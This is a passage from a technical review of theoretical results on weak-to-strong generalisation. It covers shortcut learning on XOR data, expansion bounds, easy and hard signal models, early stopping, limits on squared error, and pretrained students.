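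They prove that if λ is small enough, a two-layer ReLU network learns to follow the shortcut x₃ and fails to learn XOR. Its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on those where it is wrong. This happens even with roughly the number of examples that would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The network initially learns the shortcut faster than XOR because a unit can detect the shortcut with a single weight, whereas XOR depends on two coordinates together. In d dimensions, the initial gradient towards the shortcut is larger than the one towards XOR by a factor of about √d. The network soon classifies nearly all examples correctly and with confidence. Those examples then contribute very little to the gradient, so almost no gradient remains for learning XOR.

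The theorem needs an almost perfect shortcut, with λ shrinking towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. When more examples contradict the shortcut, they keep the loss high and the network may recover. For a simplified model of one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the rate at which the XOR signal grows once the shortcut has settled:

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do, so XOR takes more than four times as long to catch up in the second case. In simulations of full networks with 100-dimensional inputs and a large enough λ, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The networks eventually classified both groups of examples correctly, although some units still followed the shortcut.

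There are similar shortcuts for Teacher C's labels. x₁ alone, x₂ alone and XOR each match 300 of the 400 labels. If training favours linear rules here as it does in the theorem, a network would probably learn x₁ and x₂ before it learned anything about their product. For Teacher B's labels, XOR also matches 300, but x₁ and x₂ each match only 200, no better than chance.

The comparison no longer holds with further training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the labels are true, so every exception to the shortcut is evidence for XOR, but teacher C's labels contain no exceptions to its own rule. If a student learned XOR, it would disagree with 100 of its training labels, and gradient descent would push it back towards the teacher's mistake.

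A teacher that uses a shortcut also removes the exceptions to that shortcut from the student's training labels. Suppose x₃ matches the true label 80% of the time and the teacher predicts x₃. The pseudo-labels will then match x₃ in every example, including the 20% where x₃ is wrong. This is why the theorem probably understates how hard it is to correct systematic mistakes.

### When mistakes are costly to copy

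Lang and colleagues give a general condition for a student to improve on its teacher. The student must be unable to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. They express this using *neighbours*, examples similar enough that the student will usually give them the same label. A film review's neighbours might be its paraphrases.

Informally, the data have *expansion* if examples with wrong pseudo-labels have many neighbours with correct ones. A student that copied a wrong label would tend to extend it to those neighbours and disagree with the teacher there. The student can therefore agree with the teacher more often overall by ignoring the mistake.

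One of their theorems turns this into a bound on the student's error. It applies to one class at a time, such as all examples whose true label is +1. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, the bound is

student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

Here α, which must be below 1/2, is the fraction of the class that the teacher mislabels, and c measures expansion. If c is 1, any sufficiently large set containing, say, 40% of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least 40% of the mislabelled ones. The theorem also requires the student not to disagree with the teacher too often.

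For teacher B, count all points in the same cluster as neighbours. Correct and wrong labels are mixed together in every cluster, so c is 1. The teacher mislabels 25% of each class, and the student, which gives each cluster its majority label, disagrees with the teacher on the same 25%. The bound is therefore

0.25 + 0.25 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.125.

This guarantees that the student makes at most half as many mistakes as the teacher. In fact the student makes none, so the theorem correctly predicts a gain but underestimates its size.

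Teacher C gives every point at (−1, −1) the wrong label, and these points are neighbours only of one another. None has a correctly labelled neighbour, so c is 0, and the student can copy the mistake without getting anything else wrong. The theorem does not apply, because the teacher mislabels exactly half of the +1 class. If the cluster were slightly smaller, α would fall below 1/2 and the theorem would apply, but with c at 0 the bound would be no lower than the teacher's own error.

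Expansion depends on the student as well as the data. If a different student must give a point and its mirror image the same label, the clusters at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) become neighbours. If teacher C then labels 10 of the 100 points at (−1, −1) correctly, its accuracy rises to 77.5%. The two clusters together have 110 labels of +1 and 90 of −1, so the new student labels both clusters +1 and reaches 100%. The original student can treat the clusters separately, so it follows the 90 wrong labels and stays at 75%.

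The new student does better because it is less flexible, but this restriction helps only because it matches a symmetry of the true rule. A developer might not know that symmetry in advance.

Lang and colleagues looked for expansion in a real task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled each review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often. A student that uses word counts can copy this rule perfectly, and it then gains nothing. They instead trained a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that converts text into lists of numbers. These numbers reflect the meaning of a whole review, so it is harder for the student to single out one word.

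The student improved on the teacher for negative reviews but not for positive ones:

| Reviews that the teacher labelled | Estimated expansion (c) | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory predicted the right pattern, giving a bound below the teacher's error only for negative reviews. The test used one dataset and one very simple teacher. The researchers could only estimate expansion with a heuristic search, because computing it exactly is intractable. They also needed the true labels to determine which of the teacher's labels were wrong.

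## Proofs and simulations of a linear teacher and a nonlinear student

In the four-cluster calculations, a linear teacher's labels contained no information about XOR, so its student learned nothing useful from them. Oh and colleagues include easy signals that their linear teacher can use, and some of their examples contain both an easy signal and an XOR-like hard one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the student learns the hard signal from these examples and can then classify examples on which its teacher does no better than chance.

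### Easy signals, hard signals and noise

Each example consists of three *patches*, like pieces cut from an image, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Two patches carry signals, the third is noise, and their order is random. The researchers compare this to recognising a dog in a photograph. The dog's face may be an easy clue. Its tail may be a harder one because it is small or visible in fewer pictures. The grass in the background has nothing to do with the label.

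The four signals are all at right angles to one another. The easy signals are e₊ and e₋, and the hard ones are h₊ and h₋, where the subscript gives each signal's label. An easy signal always appears in the same form, but a hard signal appears with its sign reversed half the time, so h₊ and −h₊ both indicate +1, and h₋ and −h₋ both indicate −1.

| Kind of example | Share of the data | Signal patches when the label is +1 |
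|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | e₊ and e₊ |
| Hard-only | p_h | Two patches, each either h₊ or −h₊ |
| Overlap | p_b | e₊ and either h₊ or −h₊ |

The hard signals therefore lie at four points, arranged like the centres in the XOR cluster task. Meng and colleagues used the same arrangement to study randomly flipped labels. The data as a whole are not XOR clusters, however, because most examples may also contain an easy signal, and a hard-only example contains two hard patches with independent signs.

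### What the teacher and student can represent

The teacher adds the three patches together and computes a single weighted sum:

teacher's score = w · (patch 1 + patch 2 + patch 3)

By the same mirror-image argument as for XOR clusters, a linear teacher has 50% accuracy on hard-only examples, whatever its weights (leaving aside exact ties). Reversing the sign of all three patches gives an equally likely hard-only example with the same label but the opposite score, so the teacher classifies exactly one of the two correctly. Its overall error rate is therefore at least p_h/2, where p_h is the fraction of examples that are hard-only. If p_h is 30%, no linear teacher can exceed 85% accuracy.

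Training brings the teacher close to this limit. Every appearance of e₊ pushes the teacher's weights in the same direction, whereas the pushes from h₊ and −h₊ mostly cancel. The teacher therefore relies on the easy signals and makes almost no use of the hard ones, so it labels easy-only and overlap examples correctly. Oh and colleagues prove that its error on these two kinds of example approaches zero as the problem grows.

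The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. Each unit is a *filter*, which the network applies to every patch separately. One group of m filters counts towards +1 and another group of m counts towards −1. Training changes only the filters' weights. Four filters are enough to classify every example correctly: e₊ + h₊ and e₊ − h₊ in the first group, and e₋ + h₋ and e₋ − h₋ in the second. For example, if a patch contains −h₊, the filter e₊ − h₊ responds and the other three output 0.

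The student could also copy the teacher exactly. With the filter w in the first group and −w in the second, its score is proportional to the teacher's, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z for any number z. Its architecture allows it to repeat all of the teacher's mistakes, so any improvement has to come from the data and the training.

### How the student learns the hard signal

The improvement depends on overlap examples, and happens in four steps:

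1. The teacher learns the easy signals from true labels.
2. It labels the overlap examples correctly because they contain an easy signal. The hard signals in those examples therefore come with correct labels, even though the teacher has made no use of them.
3. It guesses on the hard-only examples, so the hard signals there come with correct and wrong labels about equally often.
4. Over the whole training set, the hard signals come with correct labels more often than with wrong ones, and the student learns the more common association.

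Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) proposed "overlap density" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* as a measure of how much a dataset can support weak-to-strong generalisation.

In their simulation, Oh and colleagues set p_e to 0.4 and both p_h and p_b to 0.3. Out of 1,000 examples, about 300 are overlap examples with one hard patch each, and about 300 are hard-only examples with two.

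| | Hard patches with a correct label | Hard patches with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 300 overlap examples | 300 | 0 |
| 300 hard-only examples | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 300 |

That makes an average of 0.6 hard patches with a correct label and 0.3 with a wrong one per example. In general, the ratio is (p_b + p_h)/p_h, which is 2 to 1 when p_b and p_h are equal. Without overlap examples, the ratio would be 1 to 1, and the student would be no better off than a student of teacher A.

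A linear model could not use this majority, because h₊ and −h₊ would still cancel. The student avoids this cancellation because a ReLU filter learns only from patches that activate it. At random initialisation, about half of the filters that count towards +1 point slightly towards h₊, and the other half point slightly towards −h₊. Each half responds to one version of the signal. That version usually appears with the label +1, so training turns the filters further towards it.

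The size of each push depends on how well the student already fits the example. In gradient descent, an example has the weight

g = 1 / (1 + exp(pseudo-label × student's score)).

This weight is about 1/2 at the start of training. It falls towards 0 if the student confidently agrees with the pseudo-label and rises towards 1 if it confidently disagrees. A filter moves towards a hard signal as long as the total weight of the correctly labelled patches is greater than that of the wrongly labelled ones.

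### When pseudo-labels are scarce

As on XOR clusters, the student can either learn the signals or memorise the noise in each example. A signal recurs in many examples, but each noise patch occurs only once, so learning the signals becomes relatively faster as the number of pseudo-labels, n, grows. Write |e| and |h| for the lengths of the easy and hard signals, and σ for the size of the noise in each coordinate. Data are scarce when n is well below

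σ² · d / ((2p_e + p_b) · |e|²)

and abundant when n is well above

σ² · d / (p_b · |h|²).

The quantity σ² · d is roughly the squared length of a noise patch, and 2p_e + p_b is the average number of easy patches per example.

When data are scarce, the student eventually fits every pseudo-label, right or wrong, mainly by memorising noise. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on the ratio

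R = n · p_b² · |h|⁴ / (σ⁴ · d).

If R is above a certain constant, the overfitting is benign. The student's error on new hard-only examples is at most exp(−R/C) for some constant C, so it can fall far below the teacher's 50%. If R is below another constant, the overfitting is harmful and a substantial error remains.

This is the ratio that Meng and colleagues found for randomly flipped labels, multiplied by p_b². The extra factor makes sense because the labels of hard-only examples cancel out, so only the overlap examples give the student a net push in the right direction. Since p_b is squared, halving the share of overlap examples quadruples the number of pseudo-labels the student needs.

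The student can memorise the teacher's mistakes without losing the hard signals because it fits correctly and wrongly labelled examples at a similar pace, by using the noise in each one. Their weights in the gradient therefore stay similar, and the correctly labelled examples, which are the majority, outweigh the others throughout training. As in the earlier results on random flips, the student agrees with the teacher on all the training examples and outperforms it only on new ones.

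The result for harmful overfitting is weaker than its name suggests. Oh and colleagues show that the noise in a new hard-only example overwhelms the student's hard signal at least 24% of the time, and that half of those cases push the score the wrong way. The student's overall error is therefore at least 0.12 · p_h, but the teacher's is at least 0.5 · p_h, so the theorem does not rule out a large improvement. With p_h at 0.3, the bounds are 3.6% for the student and 15% for the teacher. A student with 4% error would satisfy the theorem and, compared with a teacher at 15% and a ceiling of 100% accuracy, would have a PGR of about 0.73. The evidence that students in this regime fail to outperform their teachers comes from the simulation.

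### When pseudo-labels are abundant

With many pseudo-labels, the student learns both kinds of signal before it has memorised much noise. Oh and colleagues prove that, in this case, at some point early in training the student labels every training example correctly, including all those the teacher got wrong. At that point, its error on new hard-only examples has a bound of the same form, exp(−R/C) for some constant C. A developer could therefore use the early-stopped student to correct the labels, as with random flips.

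The theorem gives no practical way to find this moment. In the proof, training stops when the filters' average alignment with one of the easy signals first reaches a fixed level, and a developer who did not know the signals could not measure that. The student's agreement with the pseudo-labels might be a better guide, because at the right moment it should roughly equal the teacher's accuracy, which a developer could estimate from a small set of true labels.

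Medvedev and colleagues' student always has to stop early, but this one needs to do so only when pseudo-labels are plentiful.

Oh and colleagues observed that when training continued past this point, the student's test accuracy often fell, then levelled off near or below the teacher's. They do not prove that this decline occurs, but they explain it intuitively using the weights in the gradient.

To illustrate how this could work with the 1,000 training examples counted above, suppose that at some later point in training an easy patch adds 4 to the student's score in favour of the true label and a hard patch adds 1. Overlap examples then score 5 and hard-only examples score 2. The table gives the total push towards the hard signals, ignoring noise.

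| Hard patches | Number | Push at the start | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In overlap examples | 300 | +150 | +2 |
| In hard-only examples with a correct label | 300 | +150 | +36 |
| In hard-only examples with a wrong label | 300 | −150 | −264 |
| Total | 900 | +150 | −226 |

The overlap examples now contribute almost no gradient, because their easy signals alone are enough to fit them. A similar loss of gradient kept LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks from learning XOR. The remaining gradient comes mostly from the hard-only examples. Half of these have wrong labels, and the student fits those worst, so training now pushes the filters away from the hard signals. If the easy signals keep their strength, this push reaches zero only when a hard patch adds about 0.02 to the score, and by then the student has practically forgotten the hard signals.

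The teacher's rule may also contribute to the decline. The teacher's guesses on hard-only examples come from a fixed weighted sum, which a student may learn if it has many pseudo-labels. The student could then fit all the labels by copying the teacher, which would also explain why its accuracy levels off near the teacher's.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han et al., 2025) proves that a similar decline occurs with random label noise. It divides training into two stages. In the first, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and none of the mislabelled ones. In the second, it also fits the wrong labels by learning the noise in those examples, and does worse on new data.

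Larger networks may not decline in the same way. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained several kinds of network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small, shallow and fixed-feature models became worse at the real task as they memorised the labels of the cars. Larger, deeper networks hardly declined, and did best after they had fitted every random label. The pattern was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars. However, the random labels followed no rule, so the experiment cannot show whether a large student would be equally safe from a teacher's mistakes.

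### The simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their predictions on synthetic data with d = 2,000, easy signals of length 0.4, hard signals of length 0.35 and noise of size 0.1 in each coordinate. A noise patch is about 4.5 long, more than ten times the length of either signal. The teacher, trained on 5,000 true labels, reached an accuracy of 0.851, just above the theoretical maximum of 0.85, presumably because of chance in the sample of test examples. They trained students with 50 filters per group on 75, 2,000 or 20,000 pseudo-labels. The values of R in the table follow from these settings.

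| Pseudo-labels | R | Agreement with the pseudo-labels | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Reaches 100% | Stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Initially rises faster than test accuracy | Eventually exceeds the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Stays near the teacher's accuracy at first, then rises | Becomes almost perfect early on, then falls |

All three patterns match the theory. The student with 75 pseudo-labels memorises them and gains nothing, and the one with 2,000 outperforms its teacher without early stopping. The student with 20,000 does best for a while but loses its advantage if training continues. A developer who collected more pseudo-labels and trained as long as possible could therefore end up with a worse student.

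However, the simulation does not satisfy the conditions of the theorems. Most importantly, the theorems require overlap examples to outnumber hard-only ones by a large constant factor, whose value Oh and colleagues do not specify, but the two are equally common in the simulation.

The factor has to be large because of one step in the proof for abundant data. The researchers assume only that each correctly labelled example has a weight of at least 1/9, while a wrongly labelled one may have a weight of up to 1. The argument then works only if hard signals come with correct labels more than nine times as often as with wrong ones. In the simulation, they come with correct labels only twice as often.

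In the simulation, the mechanism worked with a majority of only two to one, which is outside the range the theorems cover. The result is therefore evidence for the mechanism, but it does not confirm the theorems.

The second consequence is that the theorems apply only to teachers that are already good. A ratio of nine to one requires at least eight overlap examples for every hard-only one, so hard-only examples can make up at most one-ninth of the data. A teacher that guesses on that ninth and gets the rest right is about 94% accurate. The proven improvement may close almost the whole gap between teacher and ceiling, but that gap is only about 6 points, so the proof does not cover the 15-point gap in the simulation.

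The simulation also uses far fewer dimensions than the theorems require. The proofs track how much each filter has learned of every signal and every noise patch, which is manageable only if different noise patches are nearly at right angles. To ensure this, they require the number of dimensions to exceed the square of the teacher's number of training examples. For 5,000 examples, that would mean at least 25 million dimensions, while the simulation uses 2,000.

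The student with 2,000 pseudo-labels may fall between the scarce-data and abundant-data regimes, where neither theorem applies. Oh and colleagues present it as a case of scarce data, but with these settings the limit for that regime is at most about 114 examples. The formula for abundant data gives a threshold of about 544 before including its unspecified constant and logarithm, which could raise it above 2,000.

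### The test on handwritten digits

Oh and colleagues also tried a more realistic task based on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They made the digits 4 to 9 very faint by multiplying their pixel values by 0.02, and left 0 to 3 at full brightness. They replaced the border of each image with random noise, then joined pairs of images in which both digits were even or both were odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. Pairs of bright digits correspond to easy-only examples, pairs of faint digits to hard-only ones, and mixed pairs to overlap ones.

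The teacher was a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on 500 true labels. The student was a larger convolutional network. The table gives the average accuracy ± standard deviation over five runs.

| Pseudo-labels | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 ± 0.45 | 84.62 ± 3.95 | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 ± 0.13 | 88.34 ± 1.28 | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 ± 1.50 | 88.46 ± 2.85 | +2.04 |
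| 2,000 | 86.69 ± 0.52 | 87.44 ± 2.73 | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 ± 1.39 | 86.55 ± 1.22 | +0.69 |

The average gain is negative at first, then rises and falls again, as the theory predicts. The student in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear model also gains only from a moderate number of pseudo-labels. Every student in the MNIST test trained for 300 passes through its data, so overtraining could explain the smaller gains at 2,000 and 2,500. Stopping some of those students earlier would test this directly.

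The results vary too much between runs to establish the pattern firmly. At 1,000 pseudo-labels, the gain is about four times its standard error (the uncertainty in an average over five runs), so it is probably real. At the other four sizes, the difference between student and teacher is less than 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The evidence for a fall after 1,000 is therefore suggestive at best. The results also include no ceiling, so a PGR cannot be calculated from them.

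Even a clear result would have tested only part of the theory, the general idea that students can learn a difficult signal from examples that also contain an easy one. The faint digits do not appear with reversed signs, so the task has no XOR structure and a linear model would not have to guess on them. The teacher is not linear either. If the digits are about equally common, 36% of pairs contain two faint digits, and a teacher that guessed on those would reach at most 82%. The teachers reached about 86%, so they must have learned something from the faint digits.

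The students trained on the synthetic data and on MNIST also both started from random weights. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists this lack of pretraining as one of the gaps between Oh and colleagues' theory and the experiments with language models. Others include the theory's convolutional architecture and its teacher, which does not specialise in one task out of many.

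## Results from other simplified models

Oh and colleagues' results depend on a particular combination of a linear teacher, a ReLU student and overlap examples. Other researchers have studied weak-to-strong generalisation in models without clusters or XOR-like signals. Most of these models are linear or train only a linear output layer, which makes exact calculations easier but rules out feature learning.

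### A near-random teacher and a near-perfect student

In Wu and Sahai's model, each input is a long list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and the label is the sign of one of them, x₁. The teacher and student represent the same examples with different features. In the student's features, a small group of favoured directions, including x₁, varies much more than the rest. In the teacher's features, this difference in variation is smaller.

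Both models are linear and have more features than training examples, so many sets of weights would fit every label exactly. Each model uses the smallest such weights, which gradient descent also tends to reach if it starts from zero.

The theorem expresses every quantity as a power of n, the number of true labels that the teacher receives. For example, with n = 1,000 and one choice of powers that meets the theorem's conditions, both models have a million features, about 32 of which are favoured. The favoured features have a variance of about 126 for the student and 16 for the teacher, compared with about 1 for the others. As n grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has more than about n^1.2 pseudo-labels (4,000 in this example, ignoring constants) and 50% if it has fewer.

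The student's accuracy depends on λ, the ratio of signal to noise in its score:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

A λ of 0.1 gives 53%, 1 gives 75% and 10 gives 97%. Each pseudo-label is only slightly more likely than chance to match the sign of x₁, but the student's features magnify x₁, and this slight agreement adds up over thousands of examples. The teacher's errors are spread over a huge number of directions that have little influence on the student.

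The student succeeds because its features emphasise the right direction. If teacher and student had identical features, the conditions for the teacher to fail and the student to succeed could not both hold, so a model cannot improve itself in this way.

More pseudo-labels help only up to a point. The theorem sets an upper limit on their number (about 8,000 in the illustration). Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once pseudo-labels far outnumber features. They also expect imitation if the teacher relies mostly on a wrong direction that is moderately prominent in the student's features.

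### Stopping before the student copies the errors

Medvedev and colleagues study regression, predicting a number instead of a category. They measure squared error, the average of (prediction − true value)², on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. The teacher and student differ only in how many random units they have. In the analysis, the student has unlimited width and unlimited pseudo-labelled data, so it would copy the teacher exactly if it trained for long enough.

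The student does not learn every part of the teacher's predictions at the same speed. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − exp(−λt)

of each pattern, where λ now measures how strongly the student's features respond to that pattern. Suppose λ is 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second. By t = 500, it has learned at least 99% of both. If the truth lies in the fast pattern and most of the teacher's error in the slow one, the student should stop at around t = 5. The researchers prove that the errors of a large enough teacher do lie mostly in slow patterns.

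A small example shows how much a student can improve on its teacher. Suppose the true value is z and v is an unrelated pattern, both with an average square of 1. If the teacher predicts 0.9z + 0.3v, its average squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A student that has learned all of the teacher's z part and none of the v part predicts 0.9z, so its error is 0.1² = 0.01. This remaining error comes from the missing tenth of z, which the student has not recovered.

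The teacher's predictions fall short of z because the teacher minimises squared error. If it cannot separate z from v, scaling up its predictions to include all of z would add more error from v than it would remove. The student cannot infer from these predictions that the true values are larger.

Medvedev and colleagues turn this into a general limit. If T is the teacher's squared error, then

student's squared error ≥ (√(1 + 3T) − √(1 − T))² / 4 ≥ ¾T².

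When the teacher's error T is 0.1, the student's error is at least about 0.009. This minimum rises to 0.19 when T is 0.5 and to 0.65 when T is 0.9. A very poor regression teacher will therefore produce a poor student.

The limit applies whatever features the student has, even pretrained ones, as long as its output layer starts from zero. A chain of students, each trained on the predictions of the previous one, is also limited, although the bound weakens to ¼T².

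For networks with linear units, the student's error can provably be as small as roughly T². For ReLU networks, the proven rate is weaker, T^1.49, under a Gaussian assumption, but the best fit in one set of simulations was T^1.85.

Oliveira and Paquette close this gap for ReLU networks when the target is a single pattern of fixed complexity. They derive formulas for both models' errors at every stopping time and show that, at the right stopping time, the student's error is of the same order as T². They assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones and that the formulas describe the real networks accurately. Simulations with up to 28 input dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

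The student can improve less on the teacher when the target combines two patterns. In one example with d-dimensional inputs, the target contains a small, more complex part that the teacher can only just learn. The teacher's error is of order 1/d³, and squaring it would give 1/d⁶, but the best student reaches only 1/d⁵. By the time the student has learned the complex part, it has also begun to copy the teacher's errors there. In another example, the teacher is too narrow to learn the complex part at all. Early stopping then reduces the error by at most a constant factor, because the student cannot recover the part that the teacher could not represent.

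### Limited data instead of early stopping

Zeinalpour and Najafi remove every difference between the models except their training data. Teacher and student are both linear regressions with p coefficients. The teacher fits n true values with added noise, where n is smaller than p, and the student fits m of the teacher's predictions. Both train to convergence and end with the smallest coefficients that fit their data.

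If m is at least p, the predictions determine all the coefficients, so the student copies the teacher exactly. If m is smaller, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's coefficients that lies in the span of its m training inputs. On average, it keeps more of the directions in which the inputs vary a lot. The student improves on the teacher if the part it loses contains enough error and not too much signal. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, the student would lose the same share of error and signal, and would not improve on the teacher.

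The variance of the inputs falls off as i^(−α) in the i-th direction, so a larger α concentrates the variation in fewer directions. The simulations used p = 400 and n = 200, with results averaged over 1,000 runs.

| α | Variance of the noise in the true labels | Pseudo-labels with which the student beats its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | About 18 to just under 400 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to just under 400 |
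| 2.2 | 0.5 | About 39 to just under 400 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, then about 30 to just under 400 |

The useful range can thus be very wide or be split in two, but it always ends before m reaches p. The gain shrinks towards zero as m approaches that limit, so a developer in this setting would do best with far fewer than 400 pseudo-labels.

They also revisit the linear version of Medvedev and colleagues' model, this time with limited data, a student of limited width and no early stopping. In one configuration, 20 of the 400 inputs carry the signal, the teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 pseudo-labels, no gain with about 143 to 650, and a gain again above about 650.

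The gap in the middle includes the point where the number of pseudo-labels equals the number of student features, which makes the fit very unstable. Above 650 pseudo-labels, the student cannot copy the teacher exactly because it has fewer than 400 features, and extra pseudo-labels only make its estimates more precise. In this version, unlike the first, the student must have more features than the teacher to gain anything.

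### Comparing the models

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound that applies to many kinds of regression model:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

with all three measured as squared error. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the student can output only multiples of z. The closest it can get to 0.9z + 0.3v is 0.9z. The disagreement is 0.3² = 0.09, and the student's error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The theorem requires the student to find the best fit to the teacher within a set of functions that contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. Training only a linear output layer satisfies convexity, but training a whole network generally does not. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, the disagreement is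 zero and the theorem guarantees no gain.

The table compares the models on three practical questions.

| Model | Must the student be more expressive? | Do more pseudo-labels help? | Is early stopping needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Yes, a linear student could not use the hard signals | Yes, but with very many the gain may not last | Only when pseudo-labels are plentiful |
| Wu and Sahai | It needs features that emphasise the right direction | Yes, above a threshold, but imitation is likely with very many | No |
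| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | It is wider by design | Not studied, as the supply is unlimited | Yes |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, equal capacity | No | Only within certain ranges, and never from p upwards | No |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, wider student | Yes | Depends on the student's width | No |
| Charikar and colleagues | No, but it must be able to represent the truth and unable to copy the teacher | Yes, they make the bound more precise | No |

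The answer to each of the three questions varies between models. The differences over early stopping are the easiest to explain. Medvedev and colleagues give their student unlimited width and data, so only stopping training early can prevent it from copying the teacher. In the other models, limited data, limited width or a restricted set of functions can prevent copying.

To improve on the teacher, the student must lose more of the teacher's error than of its signal, so preventing an exact copy is not enough. The four-cluster calculations agree: the student corrected mistakes scattered across clusters but copied a mistake that filled a whole cluster. In the regression models, the student likewise copies errors in the directions it learns most easily. Where the mistakes lie therefore matters in both kinds of model, but the advice on how much data to collect and when to stop training does not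 transfer between them.

### Squared error and classification error

Two of these results seem to contradict each other. According to Medvedev and colleagues, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does too. Oh and colleagues prove that their student's error approaches zero while the teacher's stays at about half the fraction of examples that are hard-only.

Feature learning does not seem to explain the difference, although only the second student changes its first layer. Wu and Sahai's student has fixed features and still becomes almost perfect with a teacher that is barely better than chance. The proof of the squared-error limit requires only that neither model could fit its own targets better by scaling down all its predictions. Even a network that learned its features would meet this condition if it fully minimised squared error, because it could scale its predictions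 by changing its output weights.

The more important difference is how the researchers measure error. The next table uses the earlier example with z and v, now treated as independent Gaussian variables, and adds a much worse teacher. In both cases the student learns all of the teacher's z part and none of its v part. The last two rows show how often each model gets the sign of z right.

| | Good teacher | Poor teacher |
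|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prediction | 0.9z + 0.3v | 0.1z + 0.3v |
| Student's prediction | 0.9z | 0.1z |
| Teacher's squared error | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Student's squared error | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Teacher's accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Student's accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The poor teacher's student always gets the sign right, but its predictions are ten times too small. With a perfect ceiling, the student's PGR is 1 measured by accuracy but only 0.1 measured by squared error. The limit on squared error is correct, but it does not restrict accuracy in the same way.

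The same thing can happen in trained models. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) analysed linear models with more features than examples, using the kind of data that Wu and Sahai later adopted. The training labels were the true ones, with or without random flips, and there was no weak teacher. Depending on how strongly the features favour the right directions, the smallest weights that fit the data can succeed at both classification and regression, fail at both, or succeed only at classification. In the last case, the classification error approaches zero while the squared error approaches that of always predicting zero. The main cause is shrinkage, as in the example. The model finds the right direction but gives it far too little weight.

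Oh and colleagues' teacher also falls outside the squared-error limit because it passes on only the labels +1 and −1. If 5% of these labels are wrong, their squared error is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Multiplying all the labels by 0.9 would reduce this error to 0.19, which breaks the condition about scaling. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, a student that minimises squared error will predict 0.9 times the true label and classify every example correctly. Its squared error is then 0.01, well below the minimum of 0.034 that the limit would set if it applied.

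These differences explain why the limit does not apply, but not how Oh and colleagues' student learns signals that its teacher could not use. Oliveira and Paquette's student cannot do this, probably because the simple and complex patterns in their data are uncorrelated. A teacher that has learned only the simple patterns therefore gives the student almost no information about the complex ones. In Oh and colleagues' data, the overlap examples link the easy signals to the hard ones.

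### The risk of relying on one model

A supervisor barely better than chance can train a good student in some settings if it provides enough labels, as Wu and Sahai's theorem shows. The squared-error limit shows that this is not possible in others. Both theorems are correct, but neither result applies to every setting.

The right measure of error depends on how the student will be used. If it only has to choose the better of two answers, accuracy is the right measure, and predictions that are ten times too small do no harm. If it has to estimate how much damage a piece of code could do, and a developer blocks any code whose estimated damage exceeds a fixed level, the same error could let dangerous code through even though the student ranks every piece correctly.

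Anyone who applies a toy result to a language model should check at least how the researchers measured error, whether the teacher supplied labels or numerical scores, how much data the student had, and what prevented it from copying the teacher.

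## What changes when the student is pretrained

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, so whatever it learns about the hard signals has to come from the teacher's labels. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had already trained on a large amount of text. A pretrained student may have learned a hard signal before it trains on any pseudo-labels. Whether random-start toy models are still relevant to language models depends on what kind of skill is hard, and for which model.

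### A student that already knows the hard part

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks, as well as vocabulary and grammar, which are easier to learn but specific to one language. Their target is the sum of two such parts:

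y = f₁(e·x) + f₂(h·x)

Here x is a list of d Gaussian numbers, e and h are perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are fixed functions. The direction e is easy and h is hard because y has an overall upward or downward slope along e but not along h.

The teacher and student are both two-layer networks, and each takes one gradient descent step on its first layer. The teacher starts from random weights and trains on true values. If the number of examples is proportional to d, its weights align with e but not with h. The student's weights already point partly along h before it trains. After one step on the teacher's predictions, they align with both e and h.

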